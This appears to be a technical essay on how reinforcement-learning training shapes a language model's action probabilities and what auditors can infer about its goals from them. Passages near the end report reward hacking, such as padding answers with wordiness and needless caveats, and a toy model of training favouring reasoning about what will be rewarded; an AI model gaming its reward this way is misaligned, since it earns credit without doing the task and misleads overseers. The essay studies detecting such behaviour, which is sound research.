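If entropy stays fixed, reward pushes the policy towards the soft-optimal one, because no other policy with that entropy earns as much. In the table, the other policy could gain 0.039 in average reward without losing any entropy. But this leads to a common slope only if the method trades entropy against reward at the same rate in every state, which REPO-R, Clip-Cov, KL-Cov and ADAPO don't do.

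Jin and colleagues' experiments include four models that ended with nearly equal entropy. One of them came from a method that scales updates to tokens with positive advantages by a weight between 0 and 1, and lowers the weight when entropy is under 0.2. The accuracy figures are averages over five maths benchmarks:

| Method | Final entropy | Mean accuracy | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.1 | 72.1 |
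| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 74.4 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 |
| Reweighted positive advantages, target 0.2 | 0.187 | 45.7 | 73.2 |

Their accuracy on MATH-500 alone ranged from 69.1% to 75.9%. This suggests that policies with almost the same entropy can behave quite differently, but we can't tell from these scores whether any of the four is soft-optimal.

### The target of a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, as the first section showed, the optimal policy is the base model's distribution reweighted by exp(r/τ). Sources disagree about whether this protects variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that the optimal policy gives a nonzero probability to everything the base model could produce, and concludes that the policy can't collapse. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues took the opposite position in the title of their 2026 paper, *KL-regularized reinforcement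 learning is designed to mode collapse*, which *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) cites. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward creates a pressure to collapse, which a KL penalty opposes but doesn't remove.

Both sides can be right under this formula. Suppose the base model is equally likely to give two answers, which earn rewards of 1 and 0.9. At τ = 0.01, the optimal odds in favor of the better answer are exp(10), or about 22,000 to 1. The worse answer still has a nonzero probability, but it will almost never be sampled. If both answers earn exactly 1, their odds stay at 1 to 1.

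With rewards of only 0 and 1, the optimal policy gives fewer wrong answers than the base model but keeps the right ones in the same proportions. A policy that has lost variety among its right answers therefore hasn't reached the optimum. Yu and colleagues found at least a slight loss of variety in every trained model. They compared training algorithms but didn't vary the KL penalty, so their results can't show how close a penalised model gets to the optimum.

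Many recent runs, including DAPO's, leave out the KL penalty, so they have no such target. Cui and colleagues found that adding the penalty kept entropy steady but lowered accuracy.

### Wrong gradients for the KL penalty

A training program may not apply the KL penalty that its settings specify. The KL divergence of the policy from the base model is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own answers. Programs estimate it from sampled answers and often get the gradient by automatically differentiating the estimate. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that this usually gives the wrong gradient, because it leaves out the effect of changes in how often the policy gives each answer.

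They analyse three common estimates, assuming that the current policy generated the answers:

| Estimate for one sampled answer | Average gradient when differentiated |
|---|---|
| log(π/π_ref) | Zero |
| log(π/π_ref) + π_ref/π − 1 | The gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π) |
| ½ [log(π/π_ref)]² | The gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref), as intended |

Differentiating the simplest estimate of the KL divergence only adds noise, so a run can have a nonzero KL coefficient but no effective penalty. The estimate with the extra terms is popular because it is less noisy, and Tang and Munos identify it in GRPO's published pseudocode. Differentiating that estimate does hold the policy near the base model, but it minimises the KL divergence in the opposite direction. The optimal probabilities are then proportional to π_ref/(c − r), the formula given earlier with Liu, Dai and colleagues' convergence proof.

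This changes the log-odds a lot. Suppose the base model gives three answers equal probability, their rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the KL coefficient is 0.04. Under the intended penalty, the log-odds are 12.5 for each pair of neighbouring answers. Under the reversed penalty, they are 3.6 between the best and the middle answer and 0.7 between the middle and the worst. Someone who assumed the exponential form would conclude that the reward gap between the top two answers was about five times the gap between the bottom two, when the gaps are equal.

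Tang and Munos tested the estimates on a small problem with a known optimum, starting from the reference policy. The policy moved towards the intended optimum when they used the correct gradient, and it ended closer when each step used more samples. The policy got no closer when they used the gradient of the simplest estimate, and it converged to the reversed formula's optimum when they used the gradient of the popular estimate.

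Training on whole texts adds the error described earlier, because a penalty in the loss ignores how a token changes later penalties. Tang and Munos show that differentiating the KL estimate commonly used in GRPO doesn't give even a partial gradient of any KL divergence between distributions over whole texts. The usual GRPO program therefore doesn't train toward the policy given by the exponential formula, however long it runs.

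### Objectives that specify the distribution

Some methods aim directly at a target distribution. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, start from the same exponential target as the KL penalty, with β in place of 1/τ. For a prompt x and an answer y, they minimise

[log Z(x) + log π(y | x) − β r(x, y) − log π_ref(y | x)]²

where a small neural network learns log Z(x). If this loss is zero for every answer, then π equals π_ref exp(βr)/Z exactly. The loss comes from GFlowNets, a family of methods for sampling objects in proportion to a reward. Unlike a policy gradient, it gives each answer's log-probability a definite target, so it pushes the probability back down if it rises too far.

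The version that Zhu and colleagues train with is different. Answers can be up to 8,192 tokens long, and log π is a sum over tokens, so the original loss produced exploding gradients. They therefore divide both log-probabilities by the answer's length. They also standardise rewards within each group, as GRPO does, and set β to 15. If r̂ is the standardised reward and |y| is the length, the loss is now zero when

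log π(y | x) = log π_ref(y | x) + |y| [β r̂ − log Z(x)]

The effective temperature is now 1/(β|y|), which depends on the answer's length and is 1/15,000 for a 1,000-token answer. Suppose the base model is right half the time, half of its right answers have 1,000 tokens and the other half 2,000, and r̂ stays at +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. The loss is then zero when wrong answers have almost no probability, short right answers are 1.56 times as likely as before, and long ones are 2.44 times as likely as before. This makes long right answers 1.56 times as likely as short ones, although both get the same reward and the original formula would have kept them equally likely. In real training, r̂ also changes as the policy improves, so the target policy changes too.

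Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on maths, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on programming. On average over six maths benchmarks, FlowRL improved on GRPO by 10.0% and on PPO by 5.1%, and it did better on three programming benchmarks. Its solutions were substantially more varied. These results support FlowRL as a training method, but accuracy and variety don't measure how close the policy is to its target. Zykova-Myzina and colleagues measured that distance for Ent-PPO, but only on small problems where they knew the target distribution.

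Other methods have a target that isn't exponential in reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes *inverse probability scaling*, which divides the reward for each outcome by the policy's probability of producing it. Rare outcomes therefore count for more, and at the optimum each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. An observer can still infer rewards from such a policy, but needs a different formula. Rewards of 2 and 1 give odds of 2 to 1, and so do rewards of 0.2 and 0.1, so the log-odds give the ratio of two rewards instead of their difference. Adding a KL penalty moves the optimum part of the way back to the base model, so the observer would also need the base model's probabilities.

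## What does the randomness left after training record?

A trained policy's action probabilities depend partly on the values of the actions, but also on the policy's starting probabilities, how often training reached each state, and luck in sampling. Training usually makes better actions more likely, so the probabilities carry some information about value. But a competent starting policy already favours good actions, which makes it hard to tell what training added.

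### Where the policy started

Mei and colleagues trained a policy on three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, using exact plain gradients and a step size of 2/5. When the starting probabilities were 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was quite close to the optimum after 100 steps. They then swapped the first two probabilities, so that the best action started at 0.01 and the second-best at 0.05. The policy moved to the second-best action and took more than 7,000 steps to move away from it.

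The cause is the plain gradient's factor of π(a), which scales each action's advantage by its probability. In the second run, the gradient on the best action's logit starts at 0.01 × 0.851 = 0.0085, while the gradient on the second-best action's logit starts at 0.05 × 0.751 = 0.0376, so the second-best action's logit initially rises more than four times as fast. Once that action dominates, the average reward is about 0.9. The best action then has an advantage of only 0.1 and a tiny probability, so its logit barely moves. Someone who looked at the policy after 5,000 steps would conclude that the second-best action was the best by a wide margin.

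With the natural gradient, the starting policy adds a constant. The log-odds of the best action against the second-best after training time T are

log(starting odds) + 0.1 T

The starting odds are 5 to 1 in the first run and 1 to 5 in the second, so the constant is +1.61 in the first and −1.61 in the second. In the second run, the best action overtakes the other at T = 16, after about 40 equal steps. At T = 40 the log-odds are 5.61 in the first run and 2.39 in the second. Dividing these by T gives estimated reward gaps of 0.14 and 0.06, but the true gap is 0.1 in both runs. Someone who knew the starting policy could correct the estimates by subtracting the constant before dividing. That correction doesn't work for the plain gradient, where the starting policy also affects how fast the policy changes throughout training.

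### Two equally good actions

Ties are a cleaner test because tied actions have equal values, which give no reason to favour one over another. Suppose actions a and b both give a reward of 1, action c gives 0, and the policy starts with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7.

The soft-optimal policy makes a and b equally likely at any temperature, since their log-odds are (1 − 1)/τ = 0.

The natural gradient adds the same advantage to both logits at every step. Their difference never changes, so the odds stay at 2 to 1 forever and the policy ends at 0.67 and 0.33. (The optimum under a KL penalty also keeps these odds if the starting policy is the reference.)

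The plain gradient moves each logit by its probability times its advantage. The two good actions have the same advantage A, so their log-odds grow at the rate

[π(a) − π(b)] A

This is positive whenever a is the likelier of the two, so the lead widens. To see how far, let w(a) be the exponential of a's logit, scaled to equal its probability at the start. Then 1/w(a) and 1/w(b) fall at the same rate, and their difference stays at its starting value of 1/0.1 − 1/0.2 = 5. The odds of a against b are therefore 1 + 5w(a), and w(a) keeps growing for as long as c has any probability left:

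| | Start | When c has fallen to 1% | When c has fallen to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of a to b, natural gradient | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Odds of a to b, plain gradient | 2 | 14 | 43 |

Under the plain gradient, these two points come at training times of about 62 and 530. The odds keep growing without limit, roughly with the square root of training time. This is consistent with Mei and colleagues' convergence proof. When several actions are optimal, the proof guarantees only that their *total* probability approaches 1, and does not determine how that probability is split among them.

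The probability of action b also falls in absolute terms, from a peak of 0.17 to 0.065 by the time c reaches 1%, even though b's advantage is never negative. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar effect for reasoning models, called *expression pruning*, in which training can make a correct way of writing a solution less likely if it is less general than the alternatives. Petrenko and colleagues similarly describe entropy collapse as a narrowing around solutions that the base model already favoured, at the expense of other correct ones. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* studies how a model's properties before reinforcement learning shape the outcome, and calls one of the effects "rich-get-richer dynamics".

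An entropy bonus makes the probabilities of tied actions more equal, and here it does so in a reasonable time. With no reward gap, the two-action equation from the section on training time becomes dz/dT = −τz/(1 + cosh z). Once c is negligible, a bonus with τ = 0.01 reduces odds of 14 to 1 to 1.1 to 1 in a further training time of about 890. Without a bonus or a KL penalty, nothing restores the balance. In GRPO the odds can also stop changing early, once every answer in a group is correct.

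Ties are common in language models because a correct solution can be worded in many ways. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch so that they knew each model's full training data. They pretrained one model only on maths problems with Python solutions, then trained it with PPO on grade-school maths. At first, the model mixed two styles of quotation mark around the description at the top of each program. During PPO it settled on one, although the choice doesn't affect the program's answer. Someone who inferred values from the model's probabilities would conclude that it strongly preferred that style.

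### How often training reached the state

For a policy with separate logits in every state, Mei and colleagues give the plain gradient as

d(s) π(a | s) A(s, a) / (1 − γ)

where d(s) is the share of time that the policy spends in state s. In a state with two actions, the share of visits and the value gap D appear only as a product. If the share stays fixed, the log-odds z satisfy

z + sinh z = d(s) D T

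up to the constant factor of 1/(1 − γ). So a state that training visits a tenth as often ends with exactly the log-odds of a state whose value gap is a tenth as large. At T = 1,000 with a gap of 1, the log-odds are 7.59 in a state that the policy is always in and 5.24 in one that takes up a tenth of its time. A constantly visited state with a gap of 0.1 also has log-odds of 5.24. From the probabilities alone, an observer can't distinguish a rare, important choice from a common, minor one.

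How much training a state gets depends largely on the policy itself, which rarely visits states it has learned to avoid. Suppose a wrong first move costs 1 and leads to a second choice, where the better action is again worth 1 more than the other. If we treat the cost of the first move as fixed, the time the policy spends at the second choice adds up to only 4.3 by T = 1,000, and the log-odds there reach 1.7. Although the stakes are the same at both choices, the policy makes the wrong first move 0.05% of the time but gets the second choice wrong 16% of the times it reaches it, because it has had little training there.

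A one-step entropy bonus doesn't remove this dependence on visits during training, because visit frequency scales the bonus just as it scales the reward. The target, D/τ, doesn't depend on visit frequency, but the policy takes ten times as long to reach it in a state with a tenth of the visits. The exact natural gradient cancels both the visit frequency d(s) and the action probability π(a | s), so it avoids the problem in every state that training reaches.

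Mei and colleagues show that the gradient is zero in a state that training never reaches, whatever the rewards are, so a policy with separate logits for each state keeps its starting probabilities there. In a neural network, updates for other states will still change those probabilities.

### Which uncertain tokens come from the base model

A language model's starting policy is the base model, and much of the base model's uncertainty remains after training. To measure how much, *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* trained the Qwen3-14B base model with DAPO, without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. The trained model wrote 16 answers to each question in six benchmarks. At every position in these answers, the researchers computed the entropy under checkpoints from different stages of training, and marked the 20% of positions where each checkpoint was most uncertain.

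After 1,360 steps, 86.67% of the trained model's uncertain positions were also uncertain for the base model. If the two sets were unrelated, the overlap would be 20%. Most of the drop came in two short stretches. The overlap fell from 98.70% at step 112 to 93.04% by step 160, stayed there until step 800, and fell to 87.45% by step 864.

This is strong evidence that the positions where a trained model is uncertain come largely from pretraining. It is weaker evidence about the probabilities at those positions, because two models can both be uncertain at a position and still favour different tokens. It also doesn't rule out a link between uncertainty and value. The base model is uncertain at positions where a proof can go several ways, and a soft-optimal policy might be uncertain there too.

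Entropy changed mostly at positions where the base model was already uncertain. Positions with higher entropy in the base model tended to gain more during training, while low-entropy positions hardly changed. So for most tokens, near-certainty comes from patterns the base model learned, such as how a word ends or how a formula continues, rather than from reinforcement learning.

### Which format wins

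Zhao and colleagues show that the base model also influences the choice between whole styles of answer. They pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mixtures that contained up to three sets of solved maths problems. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are written as code, in recognisably different styles, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary language, so the researchers could tell which dataset each answer imitated. They then ran PPO on grade-school problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

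In every mixture, the model converged on the format of one dataset, and the shift to the winning format could be complete within the first pass through the problems. Two mixtures with TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 give the most telling comparison:

| | Four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|
| Format shares before PPO | 62% OpenMathInstruct1, 28% TinyGSM | Similar |
| More accurate format before PPO | TinyGSM | TinyGSM |
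| Format after PPO | TinyGSM | OpenMathInstruct1 |

In the first run, the better format became dominant even though it started out much less common. In the second run, the worse format did, and the model ended up less accurate than in the first.

The optimum of a KL-penalised objective would give the first result but not the second. At a coefficient of 0.001, the lower of the two Zhao and colleagues compared, a lead of 10 percentage points in accuracy would add 0.1/0.001 = 100 to the log-odds of the more accurate format. The other format's 62-to-28 advantage is only 0.8 in log-odds, so both runs should have ended with the more accurate format, provided it stayed more accurate. Zhao and colleagues call the second run a failure of training, and most of their runs did end with the format that was most accurate after pretraining.

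The format that wins also depends on model size. With all three datasets in the mixture, the 150-million-parameter model settled on TinyGSM's code, while the 1-billion-parameter model settled on ordinary language. Before PPO, ordinary language was the larger model's least common format and was less accurate than TinyGSM's code. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model is better able to reach right answers in words. If so, a format that starts out less accurate can win because it has more room to improve.

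The amount of variety that survived training depended on the KL coefficient. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.01 left some answers in ordinary language alongside the TinyGSM ones. Single-attempt accuracy was about the same, and pass@64 held steady instead of declining slightly as it had at 0.001. The mixture of formats in the model trained at 0.01 reflects the penalty for moving away from the base model more than any difference in how good the formats are.

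### Traits that ride along

Training can also change how common a trait is when the reward ignores it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation that the geneticist George Price derived for natural selection. Give every answer a score s for some trait, and let ω be the factor by which an update multiplies the answer's probability. If the scores themselves don't change, the average level of the trait changes by

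Cov(ω, s)

A trait therefore becomes more common if the answers that gain probability tend to have it, for whatever reason. The covariance rule for entropy is a first-order case of the same equation, with surprise (−log π) as the trait.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and the word "therefore" appears in 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Before training, the word appears in half of all answers. If training removes the wrong answers and leaves the right ones in their old proportions, the word appears in 70%. Its log-odds rise from 0 to 0.85, although the reward depends only on the final answer.

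Soubki and colleagues checked this in a small simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. They kept the reward fixed and varied how common an unrewarded trait was at the start and its correlation with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. It couldn't spread when no answer had it to begin with.

They also trained the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic, using prompts that included another person's suggested answer. The suggestion was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The sum of the covariances closely matched the measured change in how much a wrong suggestion swayed the model. The equation is an identity that any update must satisfy, so the match confirms only that a modest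 number of samples is enough to estimate the terms. It doesn't explain why training selects one trait over another.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses this question with a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training favours reasoning about what will be rewarded, and suggests that more varied training makes this more likely. In the model, the rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to take over, and the boundary is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. On this account, whether training keeps a behaviour depends on how common it was beforehand and on the mix of tasks, as well as on how much reward it earns.

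### The case for reading values

The probabilities can still carry a good deal of information about value. Under the natural gradient, the log-odds of any two actions change at a rate equal to the difference in their current action-values, so they always move in favour of the better action. The plain gradient can temporarily move a pair the wrong way, as in the three-action example. Mei and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, it still eventually reaches an optimal policy from any starting point, so the 7,000 steps in that example were only a delay.

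Experiments with real networks usually show the same pattern. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the more accurate format usually became dominant, once from a starting share of 28%. Reward also seems to act where the policy is uncertain. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* compared ordinary DAPO with a version that used only the gradients from the most uncertain 20% of tokens. This change raised Qwen3-32B's average score on six maths benchmarks from 66.6 to 70.7 but barely changed Qwen3-8B's, which went from 53.7 to 54.2. The 8B model did substantially worse when trained on only the other 80% of tokens. So if reward leaves a record in the probabilities, it is probably at these uncertain tokens.

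Some of the remaining randomness also reflects real indifference or uncertainty. If two continuations work equally well, using both reflects indifference between them, and a policy trained with an entropy bonus will tend towards equal odds. Probabilities also spread out when the model is uncertain which approach will work. Consistent with this, wrong answers have higher token entropy than right ones.

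### Which evidence tells value from history

Several of these findings fit either account. Trained models give right answers more probability than wrong ones, but many base models do too, so this doesn't prove that training recorded the answers' value. The link between high entropy and wrong answers doesn't prove it either, for the same reason. The 86.67% overlap doesn't prove the other account, because we would also see it if the base model had been right about where the real choices lie.

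Comparisons that hold the rewards fixed and change something else are more informative. Mei and colleagues swapped the starting probabilities, and Zhao and colleagues used four and eight copies of a dataset. Random rewards and rounding errors provide similar evidence, since they shift entropy when no action is better than another. In each case the probabilities differ even though the values are the same, so the difference must come from the policy's history.

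Luck can do the same even when the starting model is identical. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) ran GRPO 60 times on Qwen3.5-2B, 30 times with each of two ways of asking the model to rate its own answers. All the runs used the same prompts in the same order. The resulting models were very different, ranging from one that claimed human-like feelings to one that produced hyphenated word salad. This is weak evidence about ordinary training, because the model's own ratings were its only substantive reward. Those ratings changed as the model did, so two runs that diverged early were soon optimising different things. Zhong describes the work as a toy project.

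Final entropy is a poor guide even to a policy's entropy earlier in training. Petrenko and colleagues found that runs with more accumulated entropy over training tended to have higher test accuracy, while runs that differed in entropy only in the last few steps performed about equally well.

There is a more direct way to check whether log-odds follow value, which is to sharpen the policy slightly and see what happens to its reward. Raise every probability to a power β and rescale so that they sum to one. At β = 1, the rate at which expected reward changes with β is

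the sum over visited states of Cov(log π, A)

If more likely actions are better on average, the covariance between log π and the advantage A is positive, and sharpening the policy slightly raises its reward. At the fixed point of an entropy bonus, A = τ(log π + H), so this covariance is τ times the variance of log π. Sharpening such a policy slightly therefore raises its reward, unless all actions are equally likely in every state it visits.

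*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* ran a test close to this one on Qwen3-8B, changing the sampling temperature separately for the most uncertain tokens and for the rest. A lower temperature corresponds to a higher β. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, lowering the temperature at the uncertain tokens hurt accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere, and raising it moderately at the uncertain tokens measurably improved accuracy. The paper concludes that randomness at these tokens is useful, which supports the view that they mark real alternatives. But taken at face value, the result also means that the likelier alternatives were, on average, slightly worse than the rarer ones, which is the opposite of what a soft-optimal policy should show.

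It also fits the rise in entropy at uncertain positions during DAPO training, since a negative covariance between log-probability and advantage makes entropy rise. But DAPO's higher upper clipping limit also tends to raise entropy, and that run used a different model. The temperature result comes from 60 competition problems, and the temperature changes may be too large for the formula, which holds only near β = 1. Very low temperatures can also make a model repeat itself, a failure that builds up over many tokens and depends little on the value of any single token.

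## What can be inferred about goals from a trained policy's action probabilities?

An observer can often infer from a PPO policy's action probabilities which action did best during training in the states it visited often. The sizes of the inferred preferences are much less reliable. A softmax model fits almost any policy perfectly, so probability differences that are accidents of training appear as differences in the inferred rewards. Observers who also know the training algorithm can do better, provided the algorithm didn't discard the sizes of the rewards.

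### Two misreadings

Suppose an observer fits a Boltzmann-rational model to the plain-gradient policy from the section on training time. The policy's log-odds are 7.59 where the true reward gap is 1, and 5.24 where it is 0.1. If the observer knows the first gap and uses it to set β to 7.59, the second gap appears to be 5.24/7.59 = 0.69, about seven times its true size. If the observer calibrates on the second gap instead, the first appears to be 0.14. Either way, the observer identifies the better action in both problems but infers that the larger gap is only about 1.4 times the smaller one, when it is ten times as large.

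The ten-actions example, where L leads to ten options and R to one, produces a different error. The one-step entropy bonus makes L and R equally likely, while a soft-optimal policy would choose L ten times as often as R. An observer who assumes soft-optimality at τ = 0.1 must therefore wrongly infer an extra 0.23 of reward for R.

Inference with a Boltzmann-rational model would have been correct for that policy, since the model uses ordinary action-values. But for a soft-optimal policy, it would overestimate L by 0.23. To choose between the models, the observer has to know whether training counted future entropy as reward, which can be determined from the training code but not from the action probabilities.

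### Why a good fit proves little

Neither error would show up as a bad fit. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and define a reward

r(s, a) = τ log π(a | s)

Under this reward, some other policy μ collects in each state a reward plus τ times entropy of

Σ μ(a) τ log π(a) − τ Σ μ(a) log μ(a) = −τ KL(μ ‖ π)

This is never positive and is zero only when μ equals π, so π is exactly soft-optimal for this reward. The argument works at any temperature and for an untrained network with random weights. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about the Boltzmann-rational model. If a policy gives every action positive probability, its probabilities are the softmax of some Q-function, and every Q-function belongs to some reward.

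For example, the policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 is exactly soft-optimal at τ = 1 for payoffs of 0.69, 0 and 0. Inferring those payoffs from the policy would be a mistake, because the true payoffs in that game were 2, 1 and 0, and no amount of further data about the policy's behaviour would reveal the error.

A good fit is stronger evidence if the observer limits the possible rewards beforehand. Ziebart and colleagues had to explain thousands of taxi trips with weights on a few road features, and their model could have predicted the held-out trips poorly. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) instead limits the rewards to program code, using a language model in an evolutionary search for code that explains an expert's behaviour. A person can then read the reward function and judge whether it is plausible.

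Some ambiguity about the reward remains even if the model of behaviour is right. Skalse and Abate show that two kinds of change to the reward leave both Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal policies unchanged. The first is *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. The added terms cancel over time. The second moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

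Suppose a button opens a red door or a blue door with equal chance. An agent that earns 1 for red and 0 for blue presses the button as often as one that earns 0 for red and 1 for blue. The difference doesn't matter in that environment, because both rewards rank all policies the same way, but it does matter if someone rebuilds the button so that the agent can pick the door. Skalse and Abate conclude that none of the standard models can guarantee the right optimal policies once the environment's transitions or the discount change. This seriously limits what can be inferred about goals, because questions about goals are often about what an agent would do in a new environment.

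### Which inferences survive a wrong model

Skalse and Abate also work out what an observer can still learn when the Boltzmann-rational model is wrong. The inferred reward meets their weaker standard if it has the same optimal policies as the true reward, and their stronger standard if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward does.

A policy meets the weaker standard exactly when it gives every action positive probability and its most likely actions in every state are the ones with the highest *optimal* Q-value. The plain-gradient policy with log-odds of 7.59 and 5.24 therefore meets it, and so does the clipped policy that gave two actions of unequal value the same probability but kept the best action most likely.

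PPO policies can break this condition in several ways. Plain-gradient training can strongly favour one of two equally good actions, and the observer will conclude that the other is worse. This error is fairly mild, since any policy that is optimal under the inferred reward is still optimal under the true one. The error is worse when the most likely action isn't one of the best, as in the three-action run that favoured the second-best action for thousands of steps, or the language model that settled on its less accurate format. The condition also refers to values under optimal play, but training uses values under the current policy, so it can steer a policy away from an excellent opening move if the policy plays badly afterwards.

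Action probabilities can be misleading about goals even when the policy is soft-optimal. In the ten-actions example with R's reward raised to 1.2, the soft-optimal policy still takes L more often than R, so an observer who assumes the policy is Boltzmann-rational would wrongly infer that L is the better action.

Under the stronger standard, only the assumed temperature can be wrong. The policy must be Boltzmann-rational, with the same temperature in every state. An equivalent result holds for the soft-optimal model. Standardising advantages over a whole batch would therefore do no harm if training converged to the right form at some unknown temperature. The theorem doesn't cover GRPO, because its temperatures differ between prompts.

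The policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 meets the weaker standard but not the stronger one. Under the true payoffs, always going to the middle earns 1, while going left 40% of the time and right 60% earns 0.8. Under the inferred payoffs of 0.69, 0 and 0, always going to the middle earns 0 and the mixture earns 0.28, so the observer ranks the two in the wrong order.

In their 2024 paper on sensitivity, Skalse and Abate examine how large the errors can get. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies the same way, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. They prove that for any continuous model of behaviour, including both softmax models, two policies can be as similar as you like while the distance between their rewards is close to 1.

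In a two-action problem with τ = 1, a reward gap of +0.001 gives the first action a probability of 0.50025, and a gap of −0.001 gives it 0.49975. The preferences are opposite, but an observer would need about 4 million choices for the difference from 0.5 to equal one standard error. The result is less alarming than it sounds because the distance ignores scale and counts a reversed preference worth 0.001 as much as one worth 1.

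PPO policies are more likely to have the opposite problem of being nearly certain. Log-odds of 7.59 and 5.24 correspond to probabilities of 0.9995 and 0.9947, which differ by less than half a percentage point even though the reward gaps differ by a factor of ten. An observer who only counts actions sees the worse action about once in 2,000 choices in the first case and once in 190 in the second.

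Skalse and Abate also find that a slightly wrong discount can lead to very large errors, with a distance of 0.5 or more, because of potential shaping. Adding 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward makes no difference to an agent whose discount is 0.99. At a discount of 0.98, the same addition amounts to an extra 0.01Φ(s′) on every visit to s′, and Φ can be enormous. A slightly wrong model of the environment's transitions causes similar errors. These are worst cases, and they say that limiting the possible rewards might rule some of them out. An auditor with access to the policy's training configuration can also look up the discount.

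Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer cannot learn both the reward and the model of behaviour from a single dataset if the only guide is a preference for simple explanations. However, the developers of a trained policy usually know its training algorithm, an advantage they would not have when observing people.

### Reading a language model's probabilities as rewards

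Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a language model can be read as a reward model. Their method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), trains on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. It treats τ log(π/π_ref) as the reward of an answer, and a 2024 follow-up extended this to single tokens. DPO's loss fits these log-ratios to people's choices, whereas PPO's loss never compares a log-ratio with a reward. For a PPO-trained model, the reading is correct only if training reaches the KL-penalised optimum, which it might not for several reasons given in the previous section.

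Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this in *IR³*, starting from the same exponential formula. For each prompt, they take one answer from the trained model and four from the model before training, then train a separate network to pick out the trained model's answer. The ideal score is log(π/π_ref) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, so the network learns an estimate of the log-ratio.

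The method was tested on Llama-2-7B with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the recovered and the true reward was between 0.81 and 0.89, and the two agreed on which answer was better in 84% to 88% of pairs. This is good evidence that PPO training leaves a lot of information about reward in a language model's behaviour.

This result is weaker evidence about the sizes of rewards, which rank correlation ignores. The ordinary correlation was 0.86 to 0.91, but rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a correlation of 0.87 with their own logarithms, so the result is compatible with the kind of compression that made a gap of 0.1 look like 0.69. Beigi and colleagues also scored a fitted network, which smooths over individual answers, so the raw log-ratios could score higher or lower.

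As a second check, they trained a new model on the recovered reward with the same PPO settings. GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers to the original trained model's in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no overall preference. But if PPO is insensitive to the sizes of rewards, a reward with the wrong sizes would pass this check too.

The recovered reward can be useful even if it is inexact. Beigi and colleagues split it into interpretable features and looked for *reward hacking*, where a model earns reward through tricks such as padding its answers. In the test on answer length, they found 22 suspicious features, including wordiness, repetition and needless caveats. Across three kinds of hacking, a hacked answer got a higher suspicion score than a normal one 86% to 91% of the time. The method needs perhaps 100 to 500 known examples of the hack, so it helps less with tricks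 nobody has noticed.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, infer a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single one. Their data are pairs of short continuations, one from a PPO-trained model and one from its baseline. They assume that the probability of preferring the first to the second is

σ(α [R(first) − R(second)])

where σ is the logistic function and α is a fixed constant. By Bayes' rule, this is also exactly the probability that the first came from the trained model, given one from each, if that model is at the KL-penalised optimum and α is 1/τ. So the method relies on the same exponential assumption.

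The distribution narrows as data accumulate, and Bou and colleagues use this narrowing to measure how much ambiguity they have removed. However, a Bayesian calculation measures uncertainty only within its own model, so with the two-action policy from the start of this section, more data would just narrow the distribution around 0.69. Bou and colleagues also retrained the baseline on the inferred reward, which reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did.

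In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to be less toxic, then tried to recover the rewards behind them. The recovered rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% and 89% accuracy. Part of this accuracy may come from the training examples, which were already sorted by toxicity, rather than from the policies.

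The results of Joselowitz and colleagues also show this ambiguity in practice. They saved a reward function after each of 60 rounds of fitting to the smaller model. Eight of these functions classified toxicity similarly well, but some heavily penalized toxic text while others heavily rewarded harmless text. They see this as a strength because it offers several plausible interpretations, but it also means that the data don't determine how much a model would give up to avoid toxicity.

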